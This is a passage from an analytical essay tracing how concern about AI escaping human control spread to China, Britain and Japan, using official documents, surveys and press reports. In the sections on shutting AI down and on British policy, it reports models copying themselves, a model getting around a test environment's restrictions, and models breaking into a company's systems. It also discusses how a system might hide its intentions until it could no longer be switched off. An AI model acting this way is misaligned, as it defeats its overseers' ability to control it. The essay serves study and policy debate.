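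For months after Bletchley, China showed no sign of setting up an institute. In June 2024 Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, raised the subject at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. In July the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, which it placed alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. Its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not AI escaping human control. Soon afterwards, however, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal required research on "frontier safety technology".

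Several groups then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that looked official. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the UN a slide that gave the network a slightly different name. The government chose none of the groups. In February 2025, the leading candidates appeared together at a summit in Paris as the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua, the Beijing academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xue's institute was one of the two hosts of the launch.

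The network's founding document calls for early warnings about AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had launched institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so on this point the Chinese network was closer than either of them to the original British idea.

Singer and colleagues give two accounts of where China's AI safety ideas came from. In their summary, they write that the association shows how "international-borne ideas about AI safety can naturally diffuse across different political systems". But they describe Bletchley as a case of "ideas organically developing within China's frontier AI ecosystem" joining an international movement, which sounds as if the ideas arose independently.

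There is very strong evidence that the idea of an AI safety institute spread to China from the West. China had no such body before the Bletchley summit and began discussing one after Britain and the United States had theirs. The launch document for the Chinese body adopted the usual tasks of testing, research and standards. An American visitor prompted one of the first public discussions of the idea.

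As evidence that the worry itself grew organically, Singer and colleagues date it to the late 2010s, well before Bletchley, and cite Chinese research on alignment and dangerous capabilities. This rules out the summit as the origin, but the worry could still have come from the West. By the late 2010s, Bostrom's book had been on sale in Chinese for several years, and the alignment research they cite belongs to a field that Western researchers had started. "Organically" is fair if it means that Chinese scientists took up the subject without foreign pressure, though it would be misleading if it implied that they came up with the idea on their own.

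The study ends by advising foreigners to create conditions in which China can "independently" incorporate shared technical concerns. This advice blurs the distinction further. It resembles the hope of the effective altruist who wanted to help the Chinese come up with the idea themselves.

### The quarrel of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay that proposed to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most advanced models so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. The quarrel that followed helps test whether Chinese officials had simply accepted a Western warning. If they had, they might drop it once they distrusted the people giving it.

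Chinese state media immediately distrusted the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported that China Daily accused the three Americans of trying to hold China back, win friendly policies at home and keep investors excited.

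Amodei also asked for tighter limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, and wrote that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes that passage and counts twelve mentions of China. A reader in Beijing could accept all his warnings about AI escaping human control and still see his proposals as a plan to keep China behind.

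The suspicion predated the essay. In May, Anthropic had published a policy paper urging Washington to slow China's AI development, and in June Science and Technology Daily attacked it in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The Global Times report that Cowhig translated had relayed the Anthropic researchers' warning of extinction without any such attack, and the newspaper became hostile when the warning came with a demand to restrain China.

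Even the hostile articles acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. The Global Times editorial warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development worldwide. China Daily called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. The experts who criticised Amodei's motives included Xiao Qian, vice-dean of the Tsinghua institute that had helped to launch China's safety network.

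The planning had not depended on American approval either. During the dispute, NDTV reported that Chinese authorities were preparing for the possibility of AI escaping oversight. In August a foreign ministry official had told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law. This suggests that by 2026 Chinese officials held the worry themselves and could keep it while rejecting the Americans. But the test covers only a few weeks, and ministries seldom withdraw a framework because of a newspaper quarrel, so it is better evidence of the worry's present support than of its origin.

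China Daily seemed to have changed its position since February, when it published "Better slow than sorry", an interview with Yi Zeng by a *People's Daily* commentator. China Daily noted that the views in it were not necessarily its own. Zeng said that training AI with human feedback would probably fail for superintelligence, which might develop a consciousness of its own. He wanted such a machine to acquire empathy and altruism by itself, and asked the countries with the most advanced AI to take the most responsibility.

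Zeng's interview was also prompted from abroad, by an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But the slowdown he proposed would have applied to everyone under an international body, whereas Amodei's would have left America further ahead. The newspaper could therefore print Zeng's proposal and attack Amodei's without contradicting itself.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a warning about AI in an official magazine. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen's article doesn't mention human extinction. His greatest fear was that deepfakes and foreign propaganda would destabilise society. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan gives the example of a fake video in which Xi announces something he never said.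 Chen also named American models as a danger to China's networks. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reported that he cited AI's use in the war with Iran as a sign of how fast warfare was changing.

For Chen, losing control means that people use AI against the Party. The experts behind the frameworks also include the possibility that AI might act against people. Both views are official, but the security ministry is much more powerful than a standards committee.

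### Pulling the plug

A Chinese official might reasonably think the police can handle a runaway program. The New York Times imagined a shutdown in Beijing based on this thinking, which would include an internet blackout. In Minval's retelling, one person the newspaper interviewed said it is hard to persuade the Party that something in a computer could threaten it, because the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones.

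The state used such powers after riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, when it cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. A government that can do that to some twenty million people has options an American president lacks. This argument would be strong if a dangerous system were running in one known building in China.

China's own experts have asked developers to build circuit breakers and one-click controls, which would be unnecessary if cutting power at the station were enough. Someone also has to notice the problem before cutting the power, and a machine that behaves as Bostrom expects would hide its intentions until switching it off no longer worked.

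Copies are a more practical difficulty. Cutting power to Beijing would not stop a downloaded copy running in Frankfurt, so China's open-weight models are among the hardest for China to switch off. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that they had told two open-weight models to copy themselves. A model from Meta succeeded in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had supplied the tools, and the copies stayed on the same computer, so this was far from an escape. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

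Blackouts are also becoming more disruptive. The government's AI+ plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90% of their potential use by 2030. If hospitals, factories and payment systems depend on AI by then, an official would hesitate to shut everything down over an alarm that might be false. Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that a dictatorship may be easier for an AI to take over than a democracy, because the AI would need to manipulate only one suspicious leader.

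Weng's comparison with Chernobyl is also a good answer. Power over people is useful in a disaster, but it did not keep the reactor under control. The Soviet state ran the reactor, the power grid and the newspapers. It could evacuate Pripyat, a town of almost 50,000 people, in a single afternoon, but it did so about 36 hours after the explosion.

### A worry for foreign audiences?

Official concern might also be mainly diplomatic. A country that wants to take part when governments write rules for AI has to discuss what is on the agenda, which since Bletchley has included loss of control. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the new association largely for this reason, and call the association a "passport" to important conversations. They found no separate staff or budget for it and no sign that it tests models. Its website appeared to exist only in English. Its English name puts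 "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order.

The first framework also has a diplomatic side. Its introduction presents it as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the regulator released an official English version. According to Infobae, Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told The New York Times in September 2026 that Beijing approached AI safety in terms of rivalry and did not intend to trade political security for an international agreement.

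However, Sheehan and Singer judge that the 2025 framework was written mainly for China itself. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN, China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI through the world's economies. Both versions of the framework also led to work on technical standards, which is of little use in diplomacy. Ten days after the 2025 version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The first version had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months.

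The Party's leaders also discuss the risks among themselves. The official account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and includes a call for monitoring, early warning and an emergency response. It doesn't specify what the emergency might be, and the session's main purpose was to speed up the development of Chinese AI.

Diplomacy is a fairly good explanation for the association but a poor one for the agent rules of May 2026, which create work for Chinese companies and earn little praise abroad. Those rules could still serve ordinary purposes, such as stopping an agent from deleting a customer's files. The evidence that the state worries about AI escaping human control would be clearer if a regulator in Beijing held back a model that answered every political question acceptably but had tried to copy itself out of the laboratory.

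## What surveys of researchers, students and the public show

Surveys cover many people whose views don't appear in official documents or philosophers' essays, including people in countries where hardly anyone has heard of LessWrong. If people there fear AI too, the rationalists can't be the only source of the fear. But most pollsters ask about AI in general, so someone who expects it to do harm may be thinking of a lost job, a fake video or the end of humanity.

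### Chinese researchers in 2021

Between May and July 2021, Zeng and Sun surveyed people in China about "strong AI", which they defined as AI that matches or surpasses humans at everything. They shared a 13-question online form on WeChat and received 1,032 valid responses. About 29% of the respondents studied or built AI, and another 27% worked in other natural sciences. Huang Tiejun helped plan the survey and contact scientific societies, which brought in 63 distinguished researchers.

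Most respondents thought strong AI was possible, 68% said it posed an existential risk to humans, and 77% said people should develop it anyway. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% must have held both opinions. The distinguished researchers were slightly more likely than the rest to see the risk (72%) and to want strong AI (79%). However, AI specialists were less convinced of the risk than people in other fields, which doesn't fit well with the idea that those closest to the technology see the danger first.

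These answers came more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so the publicity that followed it can't explain them. But the question was only whether strong AI poses a risk, and a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably say yes. People who fill in a form about strong AI because a friend shared it are probably also more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

The distinguished researchers feared that a machine might become self-aware, compete with humans for resources or attack people who did not share its ideology. The fear about resources is the closest to Omohundro and Bostrom, while the fear about ideology sounds more like twentieth-century politics. Zeng and Sun cite the expert survey by Müller and Bostrom, so they knew some of the Western research, though their respondents may not have.

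Zeng and Sun also concluded that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, but their figures don't support this. They added up everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120", and compared the total, 89%, with an international survey in which AI experts gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by about 2109. The 89% means only that roughly one respondent in nine did not expect strong AI at any date.

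In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They published the 352 responses in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). Researchers from Asia gave an even chance of this happening within 30 years, and those from North America gave an even chance within 74 years. If expecting powerful AI soon were enough to make researchers worry, those from Asia should have been more worried.

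That regional comparison was about dates, not extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was a 5% chance. But the headline result combines answers from many countries, so it can't show whether Chinese researchers were more or less afraid than American ones.

### Students at two universities

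Students at China's best universities read English and follow AI closely, so they are among the people in the country most likely to have encountered the Western argument. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University through each university's student-only online forums, and paid each student between 3 and 20 yuan.

Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed and 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, so many accepted the first premise of the argument for worrying but not its conclusion. Tsinghua students, who were more familiar with AI, were less likely than Peking University students to expect it to surpass people.

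The surveys differed too much for the drop from 68% in 2021 to 17% in 2024 to show that worry collapsed. The 2024 students were younger, were paid to take part and could choose a neutral answer. Corvino and Li also asked them whether they were worried, which is a stronger claim than saying that a risk exists. The students' ranking of dangers also depended on the question. Misaligned AI came last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and natural disasters. But when they chose the most worrying risk from AI itself, existential risk got the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance.

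Corvino and Li borrowed many of their questions from American polls, so the results can be partly compared. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Between 51% and 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development, compared with 35% of the Chinese students. Yet American adults ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction. The Chinese students worried more about AI in daily life, with 49% worrying little or not at all, compared with 72% of American adults. That question had the same wording in both countries, but the Chinese version seems to have offered a neutral answer that some of the calmer students may have picked.

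The students are weak evidence for diffusion. They had easy access to the Western argument, and most of them did not accept it.

### The newest polls of the public

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. As The New York Times noted, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. About half of respondents worldwide said they didn't feel they understood AI, so many of these answers probably reflect a general feeling about AI more than a view about what it will do.

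Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries but not China. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The United States and Italy had the highest share of adults who were more concerned, at 50%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share was also about half in Australia, Brazil and Greece, but 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

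Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, which can hide a good deal of fear. Ipsos (2026), a French polling company, asked about the two feelings separately. In India 79% were excited about AI and 63% were nervous about it. In Thailand 77% were excited and 61% were nervous. In China 83% were excited, and 79% said they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway.

The ranking of countries also changes with the question. In June 2026 the British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and China was again not included. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Americans and Canadians were the most likely to think AI would make society worse, and that Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil had been among the most concerned countries in the other poll a year earlier.

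Changes over time are more informative than a single ranking. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the 2022 poll, and the extinction warnings came between the two polls, so either could have caused the rise. The share then barely moved, and it was 52% again in June 2026. Warnings of catastrophe became much more common in those three years, which suggests that Pew's question mostly measures something other than worry about catastrophe.

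In China, optimism about AI grew while the Western argument was spreading. In an Ipsos poll published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, according to Corvino and Li. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that this share had risen nine points by 2025. Late in that period, Western essays about superintelligence were reaching Chinese readers in the numbers Duff counted. If those essays frightened anyone, they frightened too few people to affect a national average.

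### Fear before ChatGPT

The World Risk Poll provides earlier data and covers poorer countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and the polling company Gallup ran it in 2019, and the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (2020) analysed the answers of 154,195 people in 142 countries. Interviewers asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next twenty years.

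The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) reports that 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm from AI, slightly more than the 47% in North America. The figure was 11% in East Asia and 9% in China. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 51% of people in Eastern Africa expected mostly harm when the foundation repeated the poll in 2021. Few rationalists lived in Latin America or Eastern Africa, and neither region had a leading AI laboratory.

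This is the best evidence in any of the polls that people can fear AI without being influenced by the rationalists, but it doesn't show that respondents feared catastrophe. The foundation suspects that people in poorer countries expected AI to reinforce existing discrimination and inequality. The description of "machines or robots" may have reminded others of films. By 2019, newspapers around the world had also been quoting Hawking's and Musk's warnings about AI for five years.

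Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2024) reports that in 2021, 39% of respondents worldwide expected AI to mostly help, 28% expected it to mostly harm, and 30% had no opinion or didn't know.

### Jobs, misuse and machines that break free

Of these fears, job loss is the easiest to explain without philosophy. People in China were unusually optimistic about jobs years before ChatGPT. South China Morning Post's *China tops global poll for faith in AI technology creating jobs* describes a poll from that time of 20,000 people in ten countries. In China, 65% expected AI and robots to create more jobs than they destroyed, compared with 29% on average. More recently, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that Americans were more likely than any other public it polled to think AI would make their country's economy worse.

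Fear of misuse is much more evenly spread. In autumn 2023 Ipsos surveyed 23,220 people in 30 countries, not including China, for a security conference in Halifax, Canada. On average, 75% were worried about deepfakes, 74% about AI hacking tools and 69% about autonomous weapons. India was the least worried about all three, at 54% or 55%, and Indonesia was the most worried or tied for most worried (Bricker 2023, *World Affairs*).

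Ipsos' *Attack of the Drones* (2023) reports that 60% of respondents in the same poll saw a real threat that an AI defence system would break free of human control and endanger humanity. Indonesians were the most likely to agree, at 76%. Swedes were the least likely, at 45%, although Bostrom and Max Tegmark grew up in Sweden. The figure was 64% in the United States and 59% in Canada.

Indonesia is a good test because it had few rationalists and no frontier laboratory. But the online sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and Indonesians were worried about everything Ipsos asked about. The question also described the scenario, and agreeing that a military AI might escape is much easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the 76% figure is weak evidence of how many Indonesians already had the idea. In the Public First poll of 2026, many people described AI that "takes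 control" when talking about their anxieties. That is better evidence of a belief people already held, but they could have got it from the previous three years of headlines.

In late 2022, Ipsos asked adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. An average of 27% said it was, almost the same as the year before, but the figures for India, Indonesia and China were significantly higher, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023).

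So the Chinese public was among the most optimistic about AI and also among the most likely to expect a rogue program. These views are compatible, since a rogue program that causes "problems" might be something as minor as a computer virus that engineers could fix in a week. People in some countries also tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. Even so, anyone who cites the KPMG figures to show that the Chinese public is unafraid should explain this result.

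None of these international polls included a direct question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The closest comparison for China is between elite Chinese students and American adults, who differ in age and schooling as well as nationality.

### Six countries side by side

The table below compares countries to check whether public fear is higher where there are more rationalists or where AI research is more advanced. All of them appeared in both the 2025 Pew poll and the 2023 Ipsos poll. The last two columns are rough judgements.

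| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Worried about deepfakes (Ipsos) | Rationalist groups | Place in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 74% | The movement's main base | Leader |
| Italy | 50% | 68% | Small | Far from the front |
| Australia | About half | 74% | Small but well established | Far from the front |
| Brazil | About half | 74% | Small | Far from the front |
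| India | 19% | 55% | Small | Many engineers, few leading models |
| South Korea | 16% | 78% | Very small | Among the strongest after the United States and China |

Both explanations predict that the United States would rank at the top on Pew's measure, and it does. But four of the six countries are nearly tied at the top, so a country picked at random would have a two-in-three chance of being among them. The publics of Italy and Brazil are very concerned, though neither country has many rationalists or a leading AI laboratory. South Korea is strong in AI research, but most of its public is not alarmed.

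The order is completely different in the deepfake column. South Koreans, who are the least concerned in the first column, are the most worried about deepfakes. They seem to see particular dangers clearly and still think AI is worth having.

The table therefore rules out the claims that only rationalist ideas make a public uneasy and that public unease rises steadily with a country's research lead. It can't show what causes unease, partly because it covers only six countries, which aren't independent of one another. It also provides little evidence about worry over catastrophe, which neither poll measured in these columns. A national average may hide a few thousand scientists and officials whose views came from a different source and matter more to policy than the average view does.

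### Why so many Chinese people are optimistic

One explanation is that people in China see AI working. The New York Times describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots that save patients from queueing at hospitals, and assistants inside mapping and shopping apps. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and cars to attract users. Bai Guo, who teaches at a business school in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people find these products interesting and useful, while unemployment and inequality still feel remote.

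These products probably help keep optimism high, but most of them are too recent to have created it. In 2019, before today's medical chatbots existed, only 9% of people in China expected AI to do mostly harm.

The Chinese government was already promoting AI in 2017, when it published a national strategy, and its current AI+ plan aims for AI to penetrate more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027. Some parents told The New York Times they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government not to allow harmful ones. That fits the survey of students, 85% of whom wanted the government to regulate AI. In China, strict official control seems to reassure people about AI, whereas in the West those who call for control are mostly the people who are alarmed.

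The Chinese government censors some discussion of AI as well as promoting the technology. Posts about crashes involving self-driving cars have spread widely and then disappeared, and state media have compared taxi drivers who fear for their jobs to the Luddites, English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. China also doesn't allow independent trade unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West. But censors have left up a lot of writing about superintelligence, including most of Amodei's essay, so censorship probably explains the public's calm about jobs and self-driving cars better than its calm about extinction.

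The explanation that goes back furthest is economic growth. Afra Wang, a technology writer quoted in The New York Times, described how her grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her flat. To someone with such memories, AI looks like the next in a long series of improvements. South Korea also grew rich within a lifetime, and its low level of concern suggests that optimism doesn't require censorship or one-party rule. But growth doesn't always have this effect. Ethiopia and several of its neighbours were among the world's fastest-growing economies in the 2010s, and Eastern Africa was still the region where half the people expected AI to do harm.

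### How far to trust the answers

Polling in China is difficult. Foreign pollsters must work through licensed local firms, and many, including Pew and Public First, have left the country out. Corvino and Li promised their students anonymity but needed their WeChat IDs to pay them, and WeChat accounts are tied to real names. They also found no natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", so they used "frontier AI".

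Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their views in surveys. Half the respondents get a few harmless statements, and the other half get the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true, so they don't reveal what they think of the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiments was between 50% and 70%.

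Chinese respondents exaggerate their support for the Party, the most sensitive subject in Chinese politics, by roughly 20 to 40 points. The gap between China and the United States in the KPMG study is 34 points. Fear of the authorities could explain the whole gap only if people hid their doubts about AI almost as much as they hide their doubts about the Party. This seems unlikely, especially as Chinese respondents were willing to tell Ipsos that they expected a rogue AI.

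Fear of the authorities could still hide a small minority who worry about AI catastrophe, because an error of a few percentage points matters much more for a small group. A list experiment could measure that minority. Half of a Chinese sample would see four ordinary statements about technology, and the other half would see the same four plus a fifth, "AI could one day kill everyone." The same lists would work in Indonesia, Italy and the United States.

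## Evidence from Britain, Japan, India, Russia and other countries

Britain had Bostrom's institute from 2005 and DeepMind from 2010. Yet in April 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that AI's real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". This suggests that neither contact with rationalists nor closeness to the best research is enough to alarm a government. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount this history in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an offshoot of Bostrom's institute, so they are an interested party.

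By 2018 Britain had a second centre for such worries, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". The image came from Hollywood, and the speech led to no policy.

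### How Britain changed its mind

The first clear trace of rationalist influence is in Britain's national AI strategy of September 2021. The strategy is mostly about growth, but in one passage the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The word "non-aligned" points to rationalist influence because it is a specialist's term, whereas anyone might worry about machines getting out of control. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, publicly praised the strategy, asked the government to fund its promises and offered their help.

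In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, ministers still thought it premature to regulate large models. In late May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the visitors discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead a summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised them by raising the risks himself. Two people who knew about the meeting told the magazine that he wanted to know why the three had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The centre did not publish the statement until 30 May, so either Sunak had seen it early or the sources had confused the order of events.

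Both accounts lead back to the same circle of American companies and charities. Sunak also quoted the San Francisco statement in a speech that October, a clear case of textual borrowing.

The government had recently set up a £100 million taskforce to help Britain build and adopt AI models. In June it turned the taskforce towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named Paul Christiano as an adviser and said that David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, was helping with its research plans. Its partners included the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, a testing group from Christiano's research centre.

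Christiano was the only one of the advisory board's seven members who was close to the rationalists in the narrow sense. Three others came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and one was a family doctor. But the department employed only one researcher with frontier AI experience when Hogarth arrived. The government suddenly wanted to test models for dangerous abilities, so it had to recruit from the few groups that already did, and several of those had grown up around the rationalists.

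Critics saw a conflict of interest. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. It also noted that Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy when it made a grant to OpenAI, his employer. The investigators argued that a "doomist" outlook suits big technology companies because it draws attention away from the harm they do now and helps them shut out competitors. The department did not respond to their request for comment.

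Officials gave a different reason for the summit's focus. ITPro Today reported that Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose existential risk to avoid repeating work in other forums such as the G7. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, likewise said that nobody had done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* carried a reply to her that many well-resourced organisations, often with links to technology companies, already worked on frontier and catastrophic risks.

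White may well be right about the motive. A prime minister who wanted Britain to lead on something needed a subject that other governments had left alone. But that motive doesn't explain why the subject was extinction. The obvious explanation is the influence of the people who had spent twenty years preparing the argument. The critics' evidence about money is weaker, since it shows who was involved but not who persuaded Sunak.

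### After Sunak

Sunak lost office in July 2024. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that his successors turned away from safety in 2025, when they refused to sign the Paris summit's statement and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Neither step is good evidence that they stopped worrying about loss of control. The House of Lords Library describes the Paris text as mainly about inclusivity and sustainability. The renamed institute has one team working on alignment and another on ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control.

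The worry also reached people outside the AI field. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, spoke of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that AI could cause harm even if it never meant to. The rationalists also argue that a machine can be dangerous without malice, though McCallum named no source for the idea. It is the part of their argument that Chinese writers showed the least sign of developing independently.

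On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 10 Downing Street's account of the speech. He wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier.

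Burnham relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, signed by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgment that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The institute also said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI would outpace human control, and Burnham insisted that it was not "all doom". Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so at least one person involved in the government's work on AI then is still raising the concern under Burnham.

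By 2026, though, British officials had evidence of their own. The institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, and Burnham cited signs that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary promises were still enough. In the letter, which UK Parliament published, the committee also raised concern about a lobbying job for Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit.

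The spread of rationalist ideas therefore explains how Britain got an institute that tests for loss of control, but the behaviour of recent models better explains why a later prime minister from another party acts on its advice. Bostrom's institute had been in Oxford for eighteen years before British policy changed, which suggests that proximity to rationalists has little effect on policy until AI systems make their argument look plausible.

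### Japan's brain builders

Japan's discussion began among people who wanted to build human-level AI. In December 2013 Hiroshi Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu, started a study group with Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and another colleague to work towards AI modelled on the whole brain. In 2015 Yamakawa co-founded the non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. Like Huang Tiejun in Beijing, its members thought about superhuman machines because they hoped to build them.

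The founders of the study group disagreed about the danger. Matsuo, who later chaired the government's AI advisory council, dismissed the conquest of humanity by AI as a fantasy for the time being in a 2015 bestseller. He reasoned that intelligence is different from life, and that a machine lacks a living creature's drive to survive and reproduce. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), Yamakawa starts from the opposite position, that an advanced AI could acquire self-preservation as a sub-goal through "instrumental convergence". This is the rationalists' standard answer to Matsuo's argument, and Yamakawa uses their term for it.

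Koichi Takahashi, a biologist and AI researcher at the state research institute RIKEN, was already using Bostrom's vocabulary in 2018, but he did his own work with it. His paper that year on possible futures for machine intelligence, cited in a later talk (Takahashi 2024), includes a scenario in which a "singleton" gains a "decisive strategic advantage". Both terms are Bostrom's. Takahashi also considered a future in which many machines depend on one another and nobody can stop them, and he asked whether physical limits such as energy efficiency would hold back self-improvement.

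Personal contact became much closer in 2023, when the Japan AI Alignment Conference brought together about fifty people from MIRI, OpenAI, RIKEN, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and elsewhere. The opening speaker came from Conjecture, a London safety company, and Jaan Tallinn talked with Ryota Kanai, head of the Tokyo company Araya. Takahashi and Kanai then founded the AI Alignment Network, known as ALIGN. Hayashi, one of its directors, lists Yamakawa as another director and Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, as an outside adviser (Hayashi 2025). Takahashi had already been writing about superintelligence for five years, so the conference can't have started his worry, though it probably helped him to organise others.

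ALIGN is weak evidence of independent concern for another reason. Takahashi appeared with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng in the opening session of OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* in Yokohama. A count of worried scientists in Canada, Japan, America and China would treat them as four separate cases, although they appeared in the same session.

The Japanese group has mainly added a remedy. Yamakawa's "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" is that, under certain conditions, advanced AI may come to have kind values. This is in tension with the orthogonality thesis, which gives no reason to expect kindness from intelligence. In June 2025 he published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a "Japan-originated" plan for humans and AIs to live together while avoiding catastrophe. Its supporters became the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter of ALIGN in January 2026. Zeng and Hinton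 have also proposed making superintelligence caring, so this hopeful approach is not unique to Japan, which weakens the case for attributing it to Japanese animism.

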